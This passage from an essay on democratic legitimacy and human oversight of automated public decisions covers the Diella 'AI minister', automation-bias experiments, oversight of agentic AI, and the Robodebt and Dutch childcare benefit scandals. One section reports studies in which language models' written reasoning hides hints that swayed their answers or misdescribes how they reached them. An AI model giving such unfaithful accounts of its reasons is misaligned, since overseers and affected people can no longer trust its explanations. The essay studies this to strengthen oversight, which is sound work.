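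In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) apply a stricter test to individual decisions. Agencies and courts get much of their authority from the legislature whose aims they serve. A decision is therefore legitimate only if it serves those aims, its reasons fit them, and those reasons are accessible. Decisions made by machine learning can fail the second condition. Suppose the law grants an allowance to tenants below a certain income. An agency applies that law when it refuses a tenant because her income is above the limit. If it refuses her because she resembles people it previously caught breaking the rules, it relies on a fact about other people, and the legislature never decided that resemblance should count.

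By this test, Ruth's simple program did better than a more accurate learned model might. It gave her a reason based on her own income, and she could see that the reason was wrong. A city could also use a model to choose files for review and then have a caseworker apply the law to the facts. The final decision would pass the test, but a tenant whom the model kept selecting would still have no good explanation of why. Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg do not reject every use of machine learning. They ask how far it replaces decisions that people used to base on accessible reasons, and not all human decisions were based on such reasons.

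An explanation can be complete and still fail to convince its recipient. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asks whose standards should prevail when this happens. Accountability becomes a formality if the decision-maker's standards prevail, but if the affected person's do, anyone with unusual standards can veto a fair system. Binns bases his answer on "public reason", the idea in political philosophy that people who disagree about religion and morality should justify shared rules by principles that all reasonable people can accept.

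Under this standard, a city could defend a model by appealing to equal treatment, care with public money and well-established statistics, but not merely by saying that it trusts machine learning or by citing scripture. A machine's decision could pass, because Binns is concerned with how a decision can be justified, not with who or what produced it. But public reason will seldom determine an exact number such as Ruth's 10 percent, so the city still needs someone with the authority to choose it, which makes Lazar's chain of authorisation important again.

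### Accuracy and equal treatment

The accuracy of automated decisions matters to the public as well as to engineers. A legislature that grants an allowance wants the right people to receive it, and tenants in the same position have a claim to the same answer. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, sets out this argument for algorithms before raising doubts about it. Officials are supposed to follow the law as announced, and an algorithm might do so more reliably than people who are tired, prejudiced or corrupt. It might also decide cases sooner. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and the promise of a human judge is of little use to a person whose case waits for years.

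The law professor Eugene Volokh goes furthest in arguing that we should "consider the output, not the method". He would accept an AI judge whose written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) similarly argues that most objections to AI decisions rest on assumptions about human superiority rather than evidence about the quality of decisions.

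That is a fair complaint against anyone who compares a real program with an ideal official, but it does not refute Lazar's claim that competence gives no one the right to rule. If a stranger broke into the housing office and corrected every file, the tenants would be better off, but he would still have had no authority to change the files. Accuracy is a strong reason for a council to choose an automated system, but the council still has to make the choice, and it is entitled to give up some accuracy for reasons it can explain to tenants.

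### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can attach a fluent statement of reasons to every decision, but experiments published in 2025 suggest that the stated reasons often do not match what produced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a model that follows a caseworker's stray note reading "probably fraud" but writes a decision letter that mentions only income.

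*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

Mismatches also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, and none of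 the experiments involved letters to benefit claimants.

People misreport their reasons too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. An official's letter may likewise give reasons she found after making up her mind.

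If the reasons a system gives are not what led to its decision, Binns could still accept its justification, because he holds that a justification can be sound whatever led to the decision. The mismatch is a more serious problem for Lazar, who wants the right decision made for the right reasons, and for Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg, who require the decision to rest on the reasons given. Eugene Volokh's panel would not detect the mismatch, because language models are good at writing persuasive opinions.

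An agency could test the reasons in its decision letters by rerunning cases with one fact changed. This would show whether the result depends on the fact the letter cites and ignores facts that should not matter, such as a name. The agency can run this test thousands of times on a model but hardly at all on a clerk. It could also bind itself to the letter, so that a decision is void if its stated reason turns out to be false. The stated reasons would then have consequences for the agency, whatever happened inside the model. Neither step would satisfy Frost, because neither replaces officials who discuss what the letters have in common.

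### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania appeared to go further than any other government. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella had begun as a chatbot. Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) reports that the state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

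Diella could not legally be a minister, though news reports often describe it as the world's first AI minister, because Albania's constitution reserves that office for people who are eligible to sit in parliament. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". In Lazar's terms, the chain of authorisation led to Rama, so he would have had to answer for any tender that Diella decided.

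Diella addressed parliament on September 18, 2025, appearing on a large screen as a woman in traditional dress, and said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). DW notes that other people may write Diella's script. The actor who lent Diella her face, and later sued over the use of her image and voice, told DW she had worried about what her double would say in parliament. A minister's appearance in parliament matters because members can question the minister and eventually vote the government out. An avatar's speech doesn't let them do either, and they had to direct their objections to Rama.

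Nearly a year later, the work on tenders was still mostly a plan. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported Rama's claim that Diella would "eventually help monitor state purchases". By then, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over suspected tender rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). In September, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

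Even if nobody can bribe software, a bidder could try to bribe the people who choose the criteria for bids, enter the data or maintain the code. If Diella ever scores bids, Albanians will need to know who those people are and which official signs the award. The allegations under investigation may prove false, and they have no bearing on whether Diella's outputs would be accurate.

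## What a human overseer can and cannot do

Human oversight means that a person monitors a system, judges its outputs and can change or stop them. An official who signs a tender award adds little oversight without a practical way to refuse. The public seems to value human oversight. In a survey experiment on predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, participants rated decisions made by a machine alone as the least fair.

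Suppose Ruth's city responds to her complaint by appointing an overseer, Omar. The program still compares incomes, but Omar must now approve before it can stop an allowance.

### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers most of what Omar would need:

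- information, including both income figures, the date of each wage payment and the rule the program applied
- competence, meaning enough knowledge of payroll to suspect that two wages in December are one early payment
- time to open the file and phone the employer
- authority to keep the allowance running without asking anyone
- no penalty for overruling the program, even if the program turns out to have been right

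It also requires "fitting intentions", a philosophical term for wanting to protect the people affected. If the city paid Omar for each letter he sent, he could meet every other requirement and still be a poor safeguard.

An overseer can have the formal authority to change an automated decision but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

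The last condition on the list is probably the easiest to overlook. An official who wants to avoid trouble will approve the program's letters. Omar can blame the program if he approves a wrong letter, but he alone is responsible if he overrules the program and the tenant turns out to be cheating.

### Where to put the check

Omar's job is to approve each case before the decision takes effect. The city could instead have him watch the system as a whole while it runs, or review decisions after tenants complain.

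| | Approving each case | Watching the system | Reviewing complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer can check | The facts in each file, given enough time | Totals, sudden changes, differences between groups | The facts in the file and whatever the tenant adds |
| What the overseer is likely to miss | Errors in data he has no time to verify | Individual errors that barely change the totals | Errors affecting people who never complain |
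| When help arrives | Before the money stops | After the first cases | After the money has stopped |

Having an official approve each case takes the most staff time. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, the loose threshold flagged 11,400 people, of whom 9,800 were honest. Reviewing each flagged case for 30 minutes would take 5,700 hours, roughly a year's work for three and a half officials. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 380 hours, or about ten weeks of one official's time.

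In 30 minutes, Omar could read the tenant's file, check the dates of the wage payments, phone the employer and write down his reasons. In two minutes, he could confirm only that the name on the letter is right and that one number is more than 10 percent above the other. Ruth's letter would have passed that check, because both numbers were on the screen and the program had compared them correctly. An agency that promises "human review" but pays for 380 hours is therefore offering the two-minute check, since the 30-minute review would take 5,700 hours.

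Having more time for each case does not keep an overseer attentive. If a better program were right in 99 cases out of 100, Omar, working at two minutes a case, would approve correct decisions for more than three hours between errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because the computer does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the computer. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

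Watching the system takes much less time. The agency in the example flags 950 people in an average month, so if the figure jumped to 3,000 in December, an overseer could halt the letters without reading any files. But the overseer would not notice a rule that wrongly flagged the same 50 women on maternity leave every month unless he compared groups.

An overseer learns most about a case from a complaint, since the tenant can explain what happened. Reviewing complaints also takes little time overall, because few people make them. If one in ten of the honest claimants complained, which is about how often patients appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 980 reviews at 30 minutes each would take 490 hours, but the other 8,820 honest claimants would get no review.

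### Whether people defer to machines

Experiments have found that people sometimes follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists call this automation bias. Experiments have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply, regardless of experience. Radiologists are experts looking at the evidence directly, so Omar, who has two numbers to work from, is unlikely to do better.

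Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for the same bias in public administration, in three experiments in the Netherlands published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, which contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm any more than the expert. The same was true in the second, with 904 participants, but people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

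In their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. If they are right, the absence of bias may not last. Selective adherence is also hard to detect from inside an office, because each decision to accept or reject the advice can look reasonable on its own.

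### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a larger test in 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used this data to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to.

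In one study, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a model that used both, and that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

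The warning made little difference. Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one, which also led people to choose against Italians.

Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion. Their finding is more worrying than simple deference would be, because it suggests that overseers can ignore much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias.

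In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to overrule the model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, says that human oversight alone will not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

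The experiment has an important limit. The researchers deliberately gave the models only facts that participants could also see. Participants could not question the applicants, so they could add only their own preferences. Omar can phone applicants to learn more.

### Whether people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper compares these using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

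People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27), which is what most overseers do. For writing and other creative tasks, the estimate was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

What mattered most was who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding the person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this:

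| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, while people who are poor at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't. In government, having a person approve each case may therefore reduce accuracy more as systems improve, unless the overseers have some advantage the system lacks.

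An agency that now relies on officials alone can expect better decisions if it gives them a good system. But if an agency already has a system that is more accurate than its officials, it should not expect to improve average accuracy by having them approve each output. The pooled results varied widely, however, and some experiments used students or online workers.

On average across these experiments, neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, though many people hope that explanations will help overseers. Explanations can also make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and made worse choices when the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, readable explanation.

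### Overseeing language models

All these experiments used technology that is now outdated, and most tested systems that gave a score or a label. A language model gives its overseer several paragraphs of fluent argument, which might make errors easier to find or easier to believe.

A trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 suggests the latter. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, against about 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that gives doctors less practice in finding them.

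Some offices have no oversight arrangements for a model because it was never officially introduced. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who make policy on AI in British public services or work with it, with a focus on children with special educational needs. Interviewees described council staff secretly using ChatGPT and pasting confidential case notes into it. One reported that traffic from a council to ChatGPT came from over a thousand users a month. A caseworker who does this is the only person overseeing the model, and a manager who later reads the report may not know that it contains model output to check.

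### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Governments prescribed human oversight well before they had good evidence that it worked. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for oversight to be "meaningful".

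He found a weakness in each approach. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click a button. Officials who do have discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often overruled risk scores to detain people whose scores favored release, and have often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight precisely, and the measures they suggested, such as explanations, had mostly failed in experiments.

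Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes bad systems acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's worries about its quality apply. In his view, an agency that does not trust a system without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

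*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) similarly argues that nobody can give a score the right weight without knowing what went into it. COMPAS includes a question about how hard it is for defendants to find a job above the minimum wage. A judge who sees a high score and a file showing that the defendant is unemployed may be counting his unemployment twice, and has no way to find out. Telling judges they may disagree with the score does not help them decide how far to depart from it.

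How often an overseer disagrees with the system is, on its own, poor evidence that oversight is real, though some regulators have treated frequent disagreement as a sign of it. Suppose an overseer at the agency in the example overrules one flag in ten, or 1,140 of the 11,400. He will clear about 980 honest people and 160 frauds if he picks at random, and 1,140 honest people if he picks perfectly. To find out how well he is picking, the agency has to have someone else reinvestigate a sample of the flags he upheld and the ones he overruled. It could also slip in files with known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

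*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies use to make products look greener than they are. Engineers originally used the phrase for remote-controlled machines, where sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. A benefits decision has no such loop, so the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees or can change. The paper advises readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Most of the policies Green reviewed did not require agencies to answer these questions.

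Green's evidence is stronger against relying on human overseers than against having them. Much of it concerns how accurately people make predictions, which is only part of what an official does for a tenant. Green wants agencies to justify a system publicly before they adopt it, and he does not propose leaving decisions to machines.

### What overseers do well

The best evidence that overseers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, where a fault caused the county's child welfare software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that hotline staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike participants in most experiments, the staff had information of their own, since they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

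This suggests that an overseer is most useful when he can learn something that is not in the system's data, a condition that the usual lists leave out or treat as part of "information". If Omar sees only the two income figures, he can only repeat the program's subtraction. If he phones Ruth, she can tell him in a minute that her employer paid early. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from a German research institute, similarly argues that the judgement of bank staff is indispensable when a borrower's circumstances are too complicated for the model.

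But extra information does not guarantee a better decision. In 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the marks of 162 new college students. A formula that used only school rank and an aptitude test did slightly better than counsellors who also had interviews and personality tests. *Supervising Automated Decisions* points out that the counsellors gave school rank and the aptitude test too much weight and did not use the other information systematically. An overseer probably helps more by checking specific facts, such as a pay date, than by forming a general impression of a person.

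Listening to people is also valuable regardless of the outcome. Ruth might have accepted a short suspension more easily from someone who had listened to her and could explain it. If the city had restored her money without explanation, she would still have had no reason to expect better treatment next December.

An overseer can also show mercy when the program is right. Suppose a tenant failed to report a pay rise because her husband was dying and she had stopped opening letters. Under the rule, her allowance stops. If the law allows it, Omar could let her correct the form and keep the money. An experiment that scored his decisions against the rule would count this as an error, which is one reason to be careful about judging overseers by accuracy alone.

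Discretion can also be used against people, as the American judges showed. An agency can limit that risk by letting overseers overrule the system only in the affected person's favour. Medicare's WISeR model has a similar rule, under which software may approve a treatment but a clinician must review every refusal. Overseers might still show mercy mostly to people like themselves, so the agency would have to compare how often they overrule the system for different groups, much as it would compare an automated system's decisions.

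### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but flying had become so automated that they had little practice in the manual flying the emergency required.

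Green describes how Detroit police arrested a black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to put it into use.

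Green considers them more responsible than the officers. That seems right, though the officers still share some responsibility. A detective who knows that a system is nearly always wrong has good reason to check an alibi before making an arrest. The term can also become an excuse if people apply it to everyone involved with a machine. The safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted her, and also faulted Uber for not making sure that its drivers paid attention.

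The conditions for useful oversight help separate these cases, because culpability requires largely the same knowledge and control that an overseer needs to do the job. Omar deserves some blame if he had half an hour, the pay dates and the freedom to decide, but approved Ruth's letter without opening the file. If his manager gave him two minutes and a target, most of the blame belongs to the manager. An agency should therefore record how much time and freedom its overseers had, because after a failure it will have an incentive to overstate both.

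### Whom citizens blame

Officials may follow a system because they expect the public to punish them for overruling it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this fear in two survey experiments with three representative samples of Americans. Participants read about a judge who followed or rejected advice from an algorithm or another source in a case that turned out badly. Overall, they blamed the judge no less for following the algorithm and no more for rejecting it. But people who generally trust elites blamed the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice, and people who thought the judge was following it to dodge responsibility also assigned more blame.

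Experiments on whether people blame government agencies less when AI is involved have produced mixed results. In one experiment, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for an administrative error when AI had made or assisted the decision. A Dutch experiment with 2,483 participants found no such reduction in blame for discrimination. Participants also held a public body more responsible for an algorithm it had built itself than for one built by an outside vendor, which gives agencies a bad incentive to buy algorithms to avoid blame. The two experiments differed in both country and type of wrong, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

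These surveys offer some comfort to an official who worries about public opinion, but they provide less evidence about the people who decide an official's career. Omar has more to fear from his head of department than from the public. In Detroit, the police department disciplined the detective, and in Poland, local managers told advisers not to interfere.

### When an agent takes many steps

So far Omar has had a letter to approve. Suppose the city replaces the program with an agent that handles the whole case, from spotting the mismatch to answering the tenant's reply. If the agent takes 12 steps in each of 11,400 cases, Omar would have 136,800 steps to approve. Even at two minutes each, that would take 4,560 hours, nearly as long as giving every case a proper half-hour review.

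The city could ask Omar to approve only the suspension, since that is the step that causes harm. This is a sensible precaution, and it brings his review time back to 380 hours, at two minutes per approval. But by then the agent has already selected and summarised the records, so Omar might not notice if it had left out the pay dates.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that much of the overseer's work has to happen before and after the agent acts. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account, in which the supervisor of an automated system plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns for next time. Monitoring an agent closely removes the benefit of using one, while checking only monthly totals misses many of the harms. For example, an agent might handle dozens of emails an hour for a research leader.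 She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved every reply, and a monthly count of replies would not show that it had revealed a colleague's unpublished results.

They propose that the person in charge write what they call a normative agenda, a set of rules, limits, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. For the housing agent, it might say:

- ignore a mismatch that lasts only one month
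- ask the tenant about any other mismatch before suspending payment
- pass the case to Omar if the tenant disputes the figures, mentions illness or doesn't reply
- record the source of every figure used

Afterwards, officials inspect the logs and revise the agenda. Omar still intervenes in individual cases, but the agenda determines which ones reach him. The first rule would have protected Ruth, and a city could have applied it to her simple program too.

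When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues look for one of four failures. The officials may have left out a rule, or stated it in a way that did not carry over into the agent's instructions. The agent may have broken a rule it had, or nobody may have properly inspected what it did. Each failure points to different people, which is an advantage over asking only who approved the last step. The person who set the agenda must answer for the outcome even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This goes further than Kiener's earlier idea that people can take responsibility voluntarily, since here the duty comes with the role.

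The proposal is philosophical, and experiments have not yet shown that people can write good agendas or find errors in long logs. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the danger that an agenda will give its author an illusion of control. Inspection also relies partly on the reasons an agent records for its choices, which may not be the real ones. Logs of what the agent did, such as which records it opened and when it stopped a payment, are more reliable evidence.

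Bad rules are also harder to correct when a public body is in charge. If the research leader's agent leaks something, she will hear from an angry colleague and have good reason to tighten the rules that evening. The officials who write the housing agenda lose nothing when a rule is bad. They will find out only if they check a sample of cases themselves, or if a tenant who is already behind on the rent reaches someone who can read the log.

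## Who answered when automated welfare decisions went wrong

In the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used automated systems to look for fraud or overpayments, and demanded money from large numbers of people who did not owe it. Claimants in all three places spent years trying to reach someone who would correct the mistakes. Inquiries and courts later worked out much of what had happened, including which officials had received warnings.

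### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office records income by the year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the two sets of figures on a large scale, in a scheme Australians call Robodebt. If the figures disagreed and the person did not supply pay records, a program typically divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

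An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a simplified version of the real rule, in which the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Liam has no work for the first half of the year and claims the full benefit. He then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. He has followed the rules, and his income for the year is $26,000.

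| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| What Liam earned | $0 | $2,000 |
| What the program assumed he earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | $600 | $0 |
| Benefit the program thought he was due | $150 | Not claimed |
| Supposed overpayment | $450 | $0 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, and Liam owes none of it. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who claim unemployment benefit have usually had a change in income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, "neither produced accurate results nor complied" with the law on calculating income.

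Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches and could require an employer to hand over pay records. The scheme shifted that work to recipients, who might have to find 2010 payslips from an employer that no longer existed. A Senate inquiry heard in 2017 that the department had increased these reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, which it could do only because no officer was checking the figures.

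When the Federal Court approved a Robodebt settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Australian Government counts more than 500,000 victims, presumably because it includes people whom the scheme affected in other ways. In 2017, the benefits service took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

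The commission's report shows how often officials learned that the scheme was probably unlawful:

- In 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging would need a change in the law.
- In 2015, the proposal that went to cabinet said that no change was needed.
- In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and carried on.
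- In 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful. The officials who had asked for it left it as a draft.
- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's second law officer, reached the same conclusion.

The public criticised Robodebt almost from the start. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the findings, notes that the criticism was heavy by the end of 2016 and that the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. That month, the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's averaged debt had no legal basis.

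### What the inquiries found about ministers and officials

Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method had become policy. In the preface to the commission's *Report* (2023), she described her dismay at finding "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister. Holmes found that he had failed in his duty to make sure that cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. He testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but she rejected that testimony as untrue. Morrison rejected her findings. Holmes thought another minister, Stuart Robert, knew that figures he had publicly cited on the accuracy of the debts could not be right.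 Robert had said that ministers must defend government policy. Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the inquiry, quoted the report's response: "Nothing compels Ministers to knowingly make false statements". Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

A royal commission's findings carry no penalty, so any consequences depended on other bodies. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not demote or fine those who had already left.

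Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. It reversed that decision after its own inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026, the commission reported in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament who wants tighter rules for automated decisions, summarises their conduct in her statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Mark Withnell misled officials of the other department while they were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, in 2017.

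The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison and found that he had failed to see that the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Holmes had thought he should have asked. Both conclusions can be true, since a minister can neglect a duty without being corrupt. But nobody went to court, because the commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution either.

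### What Robodebt cost

Under the 2020 settlement, the government repaid the money it had wrongly collected and added $112 million in compensation, about $260 each if divided evenly among the 433,000 people. The claimants' lawyers had tried to argue that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, saw little evidence for this and said that a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

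The Royal Commission then used its power to compel evidence and found documents the claimants had lacked, showing who had known what. With this evidence, the claimants appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, several times the original compensation. The Australian Attorney-General put the further costs at up to $13.5 million for lawyers and $60 million for administration. The Federal Court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, eleven years after the scheme began.

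All this money came from taxpayers, who had not gained from the scheme. The scheme was supposed to save $4.7 billion, but the commission found that it saved $406 million and cost $971 million (InQueensland, 2023), a loss of $565 million before compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays working parents an allowance in advance to cover part of their childcare costs. In 2013, after news reports about gangs who had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch allowances, politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud.

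The authority began using a model that had learned from past applications, which staff had marked as correct or incorrect, to give new ones a risk score. Staff then examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave these officials no reason for a high score. One of the facts it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. (The model was separate from SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting fraud, which a court stopped in 2020.)

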